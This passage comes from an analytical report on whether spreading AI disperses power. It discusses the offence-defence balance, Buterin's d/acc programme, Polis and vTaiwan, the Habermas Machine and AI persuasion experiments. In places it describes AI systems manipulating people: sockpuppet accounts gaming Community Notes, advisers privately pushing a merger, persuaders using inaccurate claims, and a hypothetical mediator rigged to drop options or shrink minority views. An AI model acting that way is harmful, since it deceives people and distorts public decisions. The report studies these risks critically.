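In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts guided, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it uncertain whether AI will help cyber attackers or defenders more. They think the answer depends partly on who gets access to models, which research receives funding and what standards AI tools must meet. A hospital needs good evidence that an AI security tool won't shut down its equipment, but no standard tests exist that could provide it. An attacker can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, because they can keep trying until it works.

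Bengio and colleagues also point out that it is hard to settle the question by counting attacks, since recorded attacks may increase because criminals are using AI or because defenders have got better at detecting them. They find substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the danger of biological attacks, since attackers would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. They warn that very broad restrictions on AI could also slow the spread of defensive tools.

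Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attack and nine that it favours defence, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers can choose when to strike and need only one success, but defenders design the networks and can monitor them. He concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. He calls his assessments preliminary, but they fit Slayton's view that the balance changes from one operation to the next.

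Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right about pathogens and old control systems, because some areas can be clearly dangerous even when the overall balance is uncertain. But their case rests mostly on reasoning about how attacks work, and they offer no measurements of what attack costs relative to defence. Neither they nor Bengio and colleagues give grounds for assuming that defence will hold everywhere if everyone gets the same tools. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can ultimately be good for security, but only if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers.

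### Who is defending against whom

Even if we knew whether AI favours attack or defence, we would not know whether defence keeps power dispersed, because that depends on who is defending against whom. A town defending itself against criminals is in a different position from a small country facing a superpower, and both differ from a ruler defending himself against his own people. Supporters of the diffusion reply often treat these as one problem.

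How well a defence works against many weak attackers depends on how many there are and how much harm one success can do. A defence that stopped 99.9% of burglaries would be excellent. But if 1,000 people tried to release a deadly pathogen and each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding, there would be a 63% chance of at least one release. Altman's hope that the good majority would contain the occasional bad actor is therefore convincing for burglary but much less so for pandemics.

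An advantage for defence gives only limited protection against one dominant actor. Suppose attack takes three times the resources of defence, and nine small actors each have 1 unit to protect themselves. None of them could overcome another, but an actor with 10 units could overcome three at once and the others later, unless they helped each other.

A dominant actor may also have better tools. The five guards at each gate were safe against any number of intruders only because each guard could stop two. If the intruders had better equipment and each guard could stop only one, 25 out of 50 intruders would get through. The dominant actor might also gain power without attacking. A secure computer doesn't help a customer whose AI provider cancels the contract, or a country whose rival outgrows it.

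The dominant actor can use defensive technology too. Hendrycks and colleagues list several possible AI-designed "superweapons", including a missile shield that would leave an adversary unable to strike back. The shield would be purely defensive, but the country that had it could threaten everyone else without fearing retaliation.

Better defence can protect people without dispersing power, and this is clearest when the defender is a ruler. Suppose engineers in a small republic develop perfect defences. Nobody can force a lock, hack a computer or fly a hostile drone through the shields, and sensors catch every dangerous pathogen before it spreads. Every household and every ministry gets the equipment. Burglary disappears, small firms stop paying ransoms to hackers, and a larger neighbour abandons its plan to invade.

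Then the president loses an election and refuses to leave. The equipment protects him just as well as it protects everyone else. Protesters can't get into the palace, hackers can't expose his secret orders, and the neighbouring democracies can't send troops to enforce the result. A battalion that stays loyal to the constitution can't retake the television station from his guards.

The citizens can still organise a general strike safely, because their own defences stop the police from breaking into their homes or reading their messages. If the president needs civil servants, soldiers and taxpayers, the strike may bring him down, and perfect defence will have helped to save the republic. But if AI systems run the ministries and produce most of the revenue, his own defences let him wait out the strike while the citizens use up their savings. If he also controls the power stations and the ports,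 he can cut off their electricity and food without breaking into their homes.

This republic distributed its defences equally, which a real government might not do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and a government could justify the surveillance as protection against terrorists. Their test for spreading a technology is whether it favours defence, but the diffusion reply also depends on whose position the technology defends. Private messaging and a drone shield might both pass their test, but messaging is most useful to people organising against someone stronger, and the shield to whoever is already in power.

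## Defensive accelerationism tested in software, biology and information

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the search for defences that ordinary people can use without depending on anyone powerful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it. The diffusion reply needs something like d/acc, because a defence that only a government or a large company can run would concentrate power again.

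### What Buterin wants to speed up

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen calling for more enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good, but he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit will not find the right direction by itself. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

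He uses the "d" to stand for four words. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, and "defence" means favouring those that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. "Decentralisation" means that the protection should work without a large central body, and "democracy" means that people should keep the power to govern themselves and get better at doing it.

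In *d/acc*, a review of the idea a year later, Buterin (2025) explains what goes wrong if people adopt only part of the programme. If they spread technology without favouring defence, they constantly risk catastrophe, or somebody offering to protect them and then staying in charge permanently. If they favour defence but let a central authority run it, the authority can itself become the danger. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. If they try to stop technology altogether, whoever cheats most gets ahead.

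Buterin's historical case for decentralised defence relies largely on mountainous regions. Switzerland could leave so much power to its cantons and referendums partly because it was hard to invade, and the peoples of Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, used similar terrain to stay out of reach of states. The open steppes of Eurasia had no such protection, and he calls them the opposite of a governance utopia. These examples support his case on outside attackers, but they are much weaker evidence about defence against a ruler already inside the territory. Buterin also admits that where central power is far away, local strongmen can steal and oppress.

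He also thinks good defences reduce the need for coercion. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to hunt down people who spread a disease. He came to this view partly because one of his own proposals failed. He had advised a scheme in which Ethereum users voted with small donations on which projects deserved money, and he proposed letting them also pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful. Many users hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a leader are much worse at punishing than at rewarding, so it is better to need less punishment.

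Buterin accepts most of the power concentration objection. Distance and limited attention used to restrain even despots, but he fears that AI could let a five-person board keep tight control of a whole country. He wants what *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) calls "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

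He divides the technologies into two physical domains, biology and large-scale defence (such as infrastructure that survives a war), and two that concern information. He separates the information domains by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They usually can in cyber defence, which deals with attacks such as computer break-ins, but often can't in info-defence, which deals with misleading claims.

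For large-scale defence, he is less interested in missile shields than in ways to live without long supply chains, since he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from their collapse. He praises Starlink, the satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. Starlink did help a smaller country resist a larger one, but it belongs to SpaceX, so Ukraine depended on a single foreign company that could withdraw the service. Starlink is one of several defensive technologies that fail the test of decentralisation.

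### Software

Most of Buterin's software defences are meant to protect people who never think about security. Phones now contain a separate chip that can stay secure even if someone hacks the rest of the phone. Web browsers run each application in a closed-off space where that application can't read the user's other files. In 2025 Buterin added formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.

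His best evidence comes from cryptocurrency. Anyone who broke into the right digital wallets could steal hundreds of billions of dollars anonymously, yet most of that money had remained safe for over a decade when he wrote in 2023. The size of the prize makes this a serious test. But he concedes that thieves take far more than he would like, and people with a fortune in a digital wallet have better reasons than most to protect it. The evidence also predates AI systems that are good at finding flaws in software.

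Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, is closer to what AI-assisted defence will probably look like. Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of widely used software before any general release, so that they could find and repair flaws in their programs before attackers had a comparable tool. In Buterin's terms, the project is differential and defensive but not decentralised, because Anthropic chose who got access first.

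There is a good case for giving big software makers access to a model first, because this can sometimes protect the public better than equal access would. When a browser maker fixes a flaw that the model found, millions of people get the fix automatically, including many who have never heard of the model. Hardly any of them could have fixed the browser themselves if they had been given the model instead.

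Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone repairs it, though, and AI may speed up finding flaws more than repairing them. A volunteer team that can check and repair five flaws a week would need eight weeks to clear 40 that an AI system reported in one afternoon, even if no more arrived. If the system went on to report ten a week, the backlog would grow by five every week. A large company can assign more engineers or have AI draft the repairs, but someone still has to check that the repairs don't cause new failures, such as interrupting payments in a payment system.

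The clinic with the old scanner waits longest for a fix, because the manufacturer has to produce a patch before the clinic can install it. A head start for the best-equipped defenders therefore does little for those who were already patching late, and they may become easier targets as others get safer.

Better software protects people against weak attackers. Automatic updates, for example, remove most opportunities for criminals who rely on well-known flaws. Protection against a dominant actor depends on who can take the software away. The government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 also cut off the trusted partners who had been using Mythos 5 for defence. An encrypted message on a citizen's own phone is better protected, because the government can't make it readable by giving an order to an AI company.

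Defences can also create a dominant actor. *My techno-optimism* gives the example of email. Anyone can run an email server in principle, but the fight against spam has made this very hard, and a few large providers now handle most people's mail. These providers protected their users from spammers, but they also became what Buterin calls choke points, whose operators can gather information or exclude people. If small organisations can only stay safe from AI-assisted hackers by moving everything to three or four cloud companies, software could become more secure while control over it becomes more concentrated.

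His answer to choke points is cryptography, especially the zero-knowledge proof, which lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. With a digital passport, for example, you could prove to a website that you are a citizen of some country and have not already registered, without telling it who you are. The website could then block a thousand fake accounts without recording who its users are. This would stop private fraudsters, but it relies on governments to issue honest passports, and a government could issue them to as many invented citizens as it liked.

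### Biology

Buterin's plan for biology is to prepare buildings and clinics so well that most outbreaks never become pandemics. He compares cleaning the air today to the work of 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water. His plan uses better ventilation, filters and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light meant to kill germs in occupied rooms, which was still at the research stage when he described it. Cheap air testers, sewage monitoring and analysis of public data would detect a new disease early. People could then make vaccines locally from open-source instructions and give them to themselves with a nasal spray. He wants people to have a vaccine within a month of the start of an outbreak.

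Buterin imagines how this might go in 2042. A new virus appears, and prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Within a day of scientists identifying its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. These precautions, together with filters already running everywhere, end the outbreak in two months. Simulations in his scenario suggest that the disease might have been five times worse than Covid twenty years earlier.

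A simple calculation shows why the filters matter so much in this story. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if they infect fewer than one. Suppose each person infected with a virus would infect three others without any precautions, clean air prevents half of all infections, and the 60% of people who follow the advice infect 80% fewer others. The advice then prevents 48% of infections overall (0.6 × 0.8). The table starts with 100 cases and ignores the immunity that people gain by recovering.

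| Precautions | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Clean air only | 1.5 | 5,800 |
| Masks and staying at home only | 1.56 | 8,500 |
| Both | 0.78 | 8 |

Only the two precautions together stop the virus. The percentages are invented, and a virus that spread more easily could keep spreading despite both. If the number started at 5 instead of 3, it would be 1.3 even with all the precautions in place.

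Clean air also slows the spread of infection before a vaccine arrives. If each round of infection takes five days and the vaccine takes a month, six rounds will already have happened. Without any precautions, 100 cases would by then have become about 73,000 new cases per round, compared with about 1,100 with clean air alone. The first Covid vaccines took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's sequence to their first authorisation for general use, extraordinarily fast by earlier standards. Buterin's target is about a tenth of that, and it includes getting the vaccine to people around the world. AI might shorten the design stage a great deal, but it would be harder to speed up testing whether a vaccine is safe in people or making billions of doses.

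A vaccine comes late in every outbreak because scientists have to identify the virus first. Air filters take years to install, but once running they work from the first day of an outbreak, even against airborne germs nobody has identified. They do little against diseases that spread through water, food or touch, or to protect two people talking face to face. Buterin writes that "a medium amount of funding" could create a world with such defences, but he doesn't give a budget. Ventilating every school, office and bus is mostly a construction project, and someone would have to pay for electricity and replacement filters for decades.

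Still, biology may be where d/acc works best against weak attackers. If even a small group could release a dangerous pathogen, the police couldn't be sure of stopping every attempt, but air filters would reduce the damage from attacks the police missed. Nobody has to decide who is dangerous for filters to work. Filters also protect against natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if no attack came.

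A dominant actor is a harder case, because a state that engineered a pathogen could vaccinate its own people first and might choose a pathogen that gets past everyone else's filters. Open-source vaccines would help, since a country that could make its own would not depend on the state that threatened it for doses. But a ruler can dominate his own citizens without a pathogen, and clean air doesn't help them resist him. Detection could even help him. A network of air testers that reports who is infected also reveals where people have been, so Buterin wants the data protected by zero-knowledge proofs and by differential privacy, which adds noise to data so that nobody can pick out one person. But a government could leave out these protections without making the testers less effective against disease.

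### Information

Buterin's favourite info-defence is Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's. It publishes the notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, even if other notes have more votes. A note that 30 people on each side find helpful has a good chance of appearing, while one that 100 people on one side and nobody on the other find helpful will probably stay hidden. A faction therefore can't get its notes published just by having more members, and X doesn't need an office to decide what is true.

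The requirement for agreement also slows the notes down. People who usually disagree have to see and rate a note before it appears, and most of the sharing may already have happened by the time it does. On the most divisive subjects, they may never agree. Suppose people would share a false post 10,000 times without a note, and a note halves all later sharing, roughly what researchers studying X have estimated for reposts. A note that appears after 2,000 shares prevents 4,000 of the remaining 8,000, or 40% of the total, while one that appears after 8,000 prevents 1,000, or 10%. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin says that Community Notes has done a lot to help users tell truth from falsehood, but he gives no figures for its speed or its effect on sharing.

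AI could help or harm this system. It could draft a well-sourced note within seconds of a post, so that volunteers would only have to rate it. It could also run thousands of accounts that spend months posing as members of both sides and then agree with each other about a false note. Because the system treats agreement between opponents as evidence of quality, an attacker who can imitate both sides gains more from it than from an ordinary vote. Proof that each rater is a different real person would help, though governments could still invent citizens.

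Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast, are quicker. Buterin found one useful during the week in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, because people could see from the odds how much each hour's news mattered. He admits that most questions attract few bets. A rich bettor can distort the odds in such a market for a while, so it protects people best against commentators who are confident and wrong. He also wants digital wallets to warn their owners about likely scams, a more modest defence that doesn't require political opponents to agree.

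Info-defence works reasonably well against ordinary liars and fraudsters, provided it is fast enough. Community Notes can also embarrass the powerful, since volunteers can correct a president as easily as an anonymous account. But users have access to Community Notes without controlling it. X publishes the program that selects the notes, so outsiders can detect some kinds of interference, though they can't stop the owner from changing the rules or closing the system. Buterin suggests building something similar into web browsers to cover the whole internet. That would make the system less dependent on X but more dependent on whoever makes the browser.

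Public correction also works only when the claim is public. In 80,000 Hours' story about Apex AI, personal advisers told citizens in private that the company's merger was good for the country. Each citizen heard a slightly different argument, which nobody else could see or add a note to. As more people get their news by asking an AI system, a defence built for public posts will cover less of what they hear.

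### Who pays for shared defences

An economist might object that many of these defences are public goods, which benefit many people but are hard for anyone to earn money from. For example, a $2,000 air filter might save a café owner $500 in sick days and save her customers, and everyone they might have infected, $5,000. The filter is well worth its price to the town, but she would lose $1,500 by buying it. Volunteers who maintain software that thousands of companies use for free also receive little of the benefit they create, whereas an attacker keeps whatever he steals.

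Buterin takes this objection seriously and thinks d/acc makes it stronger. Companies often earn money from a central point of control, such as a patent or platform, and d/acc tries to remove those. He notes that the leading projects are proprietary in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and devices that connect brains to computers.

Part of his reply is philanthropy. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a large windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, pays for research on clean air, testing and vaccines, and requires the results to be open source. Its projects would have struggled to find an investor. But the world can't rely on windfalls to pay for ventilating its schools, and the people who control a fund like this decide which defences everyone else gets.

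Quadratic funding tries to spread that decision more widely. Many people make small donations, and a larger fund adds money according to a formula. In its basic form, each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the sum of the square roots is 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets just the $100. In practice, the fund scales these amounts down to what it can afford. The formula favors projects that many people value, which makes sense for a public good. But one person could get the larger match by posing as 100 donors, so the formula needs the same protection against fake accounts as Community Notes.

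Buterin also reports that quadratic funding easily becomes a popularity contest. Money goes to applications that people see every day and not to the obscure components underneath them, which may matter more for security. In his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a particular program. Each juror answers only a small random sample of the questions. Anyone can submit an AI model that fills in the rest, and the system combines the models in whatever way best matches the jurors' answers. This might find the forgotten components, but it only divides money that someone has already agreed to give.

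Investors can also fund defences. 80,000 Hours used its interview with Buterin to advertise a defensive acceleration programme run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. The programme covers founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas, and in exchange it gets an option to invest $250,000 in the company. It then spends another 12 weeks helping them raise money. This could work well for a company that sells security software to banks, because the banks are protecting their own money. But the café owner would still lose $1,500 on her filter, whoever founded the company that made it. Markets will probably supply defences for customers who can pay, and leave governments and donors to pay for the clinic's. A government could also require clean air by law, as it already requires clean water.

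### Short timelines and the pause button

Buterin doesn't claim that d/acc is enough for superintelligent AI. In *My techno-optimism* he considers the hope that many competing AIs will hold one another in balance, much as OpenAI's founders expected, and calls it "an inherently unstable equilibrium". His doubts come from his experience with Ethereum, whose developers didn't want too many of its computers to depend on one program. It took them years of deliberate effort to cut the share of the most popular one, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%, which market forces had not done. He thinks the strongest self-improving AI could pull ahead before anyone managed a similar effort.

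He also doubts that augmentation in its present form can last. People using tools "with their hands", he writes, could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He therefore proposes that people move from AI tools to brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually to copies of their minds that run on computers. Because he recognizes that such devices might give the powerful a further advantage, he wants an open-source movement to lead their development. But people would still have to pay for surgery even if the designs were open, and someone whose thinking depends on an implant has far more to fear from losing access than a customer of Cursor does.

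The criticism of his first essay that he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AI matches humans in three years and far surpasses them in another three, there is no time to rebuild the world's ventilation. In 2025 he therefore considered two measures for slowing dangerous technologies. He would start with legal liability. He likes making users pay for the harm they do with AI, because this favours systems that follow a person's intentions closely. Since many users couldn't afford the damages, he would also hold developers and the companies that host the models liable. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe.

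That last idea might solve part of the public goods problem, because a power company that had to pay for the consequences of weak security would have a reason to improve it. It would be harsh on the clinic, which might respond by handing its whole network to a big provider. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because small innovators need some freedom from lawsuits. He also recognises that lawsuits won't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

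If liability looked too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. Consumer computers would be exempt. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could shut down one country's data centres while keeping another's running. That would make it hard for a country that controlled the system to use it against others.

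The design is meant to be a central control that favours nobody, but it still gives power to the bodies that sign. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and a government that controlled one could threaten to do so. The scheme would also have to cover nearly every manufacturer, since a state that secretly built hardware without the chip would be far ahead during the pause. According to Coinlive, one critic told Buterin that the pause was naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

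He calls liability and the pause stopgaps. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, so a pause would only help if people used the time to build the defences.

Buterin was still arguing for more time in March 2026, in a16z crypto's podcast debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). His opponent, Guillaume Verdon, runs the company Extropic and, under the name Beff Jezos, is a leading voice of effective accelerationism, which treats faster progress as the only way forward. According to a summary on Coinlive, Buterin feared that powerful AI would fall into the wrong hands, but worried more that it would make authoritarian control permanent and inescapable. Coinlive also reports him saying that reaching human-level AI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, though he was not sure humanity could choose to take eight. He considered a delay of four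 years worthwhile, but not one of four hundred.

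## What AI-assisted deliberation can and cannot give a public

Good defences can keep people safe in their homes, but people who want to stop a merger or remove a president who has lost an election also have to act together. The diffusion reply assumes they can, and some of its supporters expect AI to make such cooperation easier.

To exercise collective power, people have to find out what they want, agree on a position, and overcome whoever opposes it. Suppose the tenants of the company with 5,000 flats are unhappy about a rent increase. A survey might show that most of them would pay a little more if the company repaired the lifts. They would then have to agree on a demand, such as a 2% increase and working lifts by spring, and make the company accept it, perhaps by withholding rent together or getting the city council to intervene. An AI system could run the survey and draft the demand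 in a few days, but the company could still refuse.

### How Polis finds out what people think

The best-known tool for the first step is Polis, open-source software that governments in Taiwan, Finland, the UK and elsewhere have used to consult the public. The organiser writes short statements, and participants agree, disagree or pass on each one. Participants can also add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another.

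Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. With 200 statements, each person's votes are a point in a 200-dimensional space. Polis uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce this space to a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the difference between people as possible. It then groups people whose points are close together.

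Polis uses the groups to look for statements that people on different sides accept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as group informed consensus. Suppose one group has 80 participants and another has 20. The first statement gets 95% approval in the large group and 10% in the small one, or 78% overall. The second gets 70% and 65%, or 69% overall. A simple vote would put the first statement ahead, but if the score is the two groups' approval rates multiplied together, the second wins by 0.455 to 0.095. Community Notes rewards agreement between opponents in a similar way.

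Polis can handle groups too large for a committee to listen to every member. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations. In the largest, which had more than 33,000 participants, a new left-wing movement in Germany asked its early supporters what it should stand for.

The map also depends on the software. Polis always looks for between two and five groups, and it reported two in about three quarters of the conversations. As votes arrive, it updates the previous map instead of starting again. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations. He doesn't claim his numbers are better, but a minister who announces the public falls into two camps may partly be describing how Polis works. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not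 designed for agree-or-disagree data.

### What Taiwan did with the results

In 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament in what became the Sunflower Movement. Afterwards, the government invited some of the activists to build vTaiwan, a platform for consulting the public, MIT Technology Review reported. Interested people first discuss an issue and produce a varied set of statements, then a wider public votes on them in Polis. Officials, companies and campaigners can then meet to turn the most widely accepted statements into recommendations.

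vTaiwan has had some successes. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, credits it with a company law that parliament passed and with several of the rules for Uber. The Taiwanese government office PDIS, in *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, says vTaiwan helped break a deadlock between Uber and taxi drivers in 2015. PDIS was promoting its own government's work, but the passage of the company law is good evidence that officials sometimes listened.

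Officials in Taiwan didn't always act on what citizens told them. According to PDIS, hundreds of citizens took only a few weeks in 2016 to agree on rules for selling alcohol online, after years of failed talks. Taipei Times' *Groups oppose bill to allow sale of alcohol online* reported that in August 2022 campaigners were still fighting a bill to allow such sales because they worried about teenagers buying alcohol. The participants' 2016 consensus did not bind the campaigners or the legislators.

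In another debate, some people wanted the state to cane drunk drivers and other offenders. The participants gradually stopped arguing about caning and converged on prevention, such as locks that stop a drunk person from starting a car, according to Boing Boing's *Taiwan's legal crowdsourcing tool is working surprisingly well* (2018). Focus Taiwan reported that a minister ruled out flogging as incompatible with human rights. That was probably the right decision, but the government still held the power to make it.

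The government can also refuse to put an issue on vTaiwan, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* points out. The platform suits educated people who are comfortable with technology, and Taiwan now uses it mainly for digital policy. In December 2024, a vTaiwan consultation on regulating AI attracted 104 online voters and 44 workshop participants, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). With so few people taking part, a government that disliked their conclusions could reasonably question whether they represented the public.

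Audrey Tang, who worked with the Sunflower protesters and later became Taiwan's digital minister, makes a more ambitious case with the economist Glen Weyl in their book *Plurality* (2024). They want technology that helps people cooperate across their differences, and they reject both a future in which experts run society through powerful AI and one in which markets and cryptography free individuals from government. Weyl and Tang treat disagreement as a resource for society because people who disagree often know different things. But cooperation tends to get shallower as a group gets more diverse. A market can connect billions of people who exchange little but money, while a committee of ten can discuss a problem in depth. Tools like Polis are supposed to help diverse groups cooperate more deeply.

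If Weyl and Tang are right, a dispersed public could have an advantage over a small group that thinks alike. But their argument is mainly about how much people can achieve when they cooperate, and in a power struggle at least one side doesn't want to cooperate. A landlord, for example, may know exactly what the tenants want and have no interest in a solution that suits everyone.

### How the Habermas Machine reaches agreement

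Polis can show people where they agree, but someone still has to write a position they will accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator to do this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

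Each member of a group privately writes a short opinion. One language model uses the opinions to generate many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the statements that do best. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements for another vote. A round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another.

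To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. These mediators received instructions and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The comparison covered only first drafts, since the human mediators couldn't revise theirs, and none of them was a professional. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, as it took seconds and a person took several minutes.

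The researchers also measured agreement within each group as the percentage of members on the larger side of a question minus the percentage on the smaller side. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, roughly as if one person in every fifth group had joined the majority. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

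In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so private mediation may account for much of the convergence, whether a person or an AI does it. But a city can't hire enough good mediators to hear a million people in groups of five, and it could use software to process that many opinions.

People in the minority made up 29% of the members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29, matching their share, in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, members' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

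The same team got similar results with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

These results are good evidence that AI can help small groups agree when nobody loses anything by agreeing. But in a negotiation over rent, a tenant who would accept a 2% increase might write that she would accept none, to pull the group's statement towards her. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, ask whether people would still take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. They also warn that in larger groups the machine might produce short, bland statements.

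Critics question whether a mediator should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want to steer deliberation towards consensus, and that steering it may undermine people's freedom to reason for themselves. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement as well as a shared view. But for a group that faces an opponent, a weak agreement can be worse than a strong demand from fewer people. If all 5,000 households ask the landlord to "consider" repairing the lifts, the landlord can do so without repairing them.

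Private mediation also leaves out face-to-face argument, which may help tenants build the trust in one another that they will need later. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that digital systems may struggle to build that trust. A tenant thinking of withholding rent wants to know whether her neighbours will hold out too, and she can learn little about that from their approval of a well-written statement.

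*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a more basic limit, that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This could include a nurse who works nights and has no time for meetings. But if she never reads the discussion, she can't tell whether her representative conceded the point she cared about most, and the AI has moved from augmenting her towards acting autonomously.

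### AI can also change what people want

A system that can write statements people will accept might also persuade them to accept what someone else wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

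The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
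| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

Debaters who went on to practise against the AI narrowed the gap but were still less persuasive. The AI wrote an average of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing when their partner had made things up.

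In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The donation effect was also gone when researchers checked about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical policy conversation lasted around 14 minutes, which is more time than most voters would give a campaign message. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change many votes a year later, but an assistant that someone consults every day has many more chances to persuade them.

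Hackenburg and colleagues see possible benefits for small groups. A tenants' association that can't afford canvassers could use AI to talk to every household. But the landlord could do the same and pay for more conversations. Even if both sides had equal access, the company that built the model could end up with the power instead, by deciding which positions the model would argue for and how well.

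### Who controls the mediator

Suppose a town council wants to close a maternity ward and uses an AI mediator to ask 1,000 residents for their views. The council chooses the question "How should the town reduce hospital costs?", which assumes that costs must fall. The mediator generates 32 possible statements, but its supplier has adjusted it so that none of them proposes keeping the ward and raising taxes. The residents vote honestly, and 80% endorse a statement about better transport to the next hospital, but they might have preferred to keep the ward and pay higher taxes if they had been shown that option.

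A bias could be much subtler than that. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest handling 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in two further rounds, partly so that people could check the statements at each level. But a mediator could reduce the weight of one opinion by 10% at each level, and each reduction might look like ordinary summarising. Over the three levels, the opinion would lose about 27% of its weight (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73).

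Tessler, Bakker and colleagues looked for evidence that the Habermas Machine had pushed people towards positions it favoured, and found none. That is reassuring about their system, but it doesn't show what another owner's system would do. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) also notes that the machine doesn't inform participants, so they may not know enough to notice a missing option.

In Polis, even an accidental change lasted more than a year. The software decides which statement each participant sees next, and its formula strongly favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everybody supports gets 121 times the weight of one that everybody rejects, other things being equal. Gelauff found that a bug had replaced this formula with a nearly even choice between statements from March 2025 to July 2026. He could find the bug because anyone can read the code.

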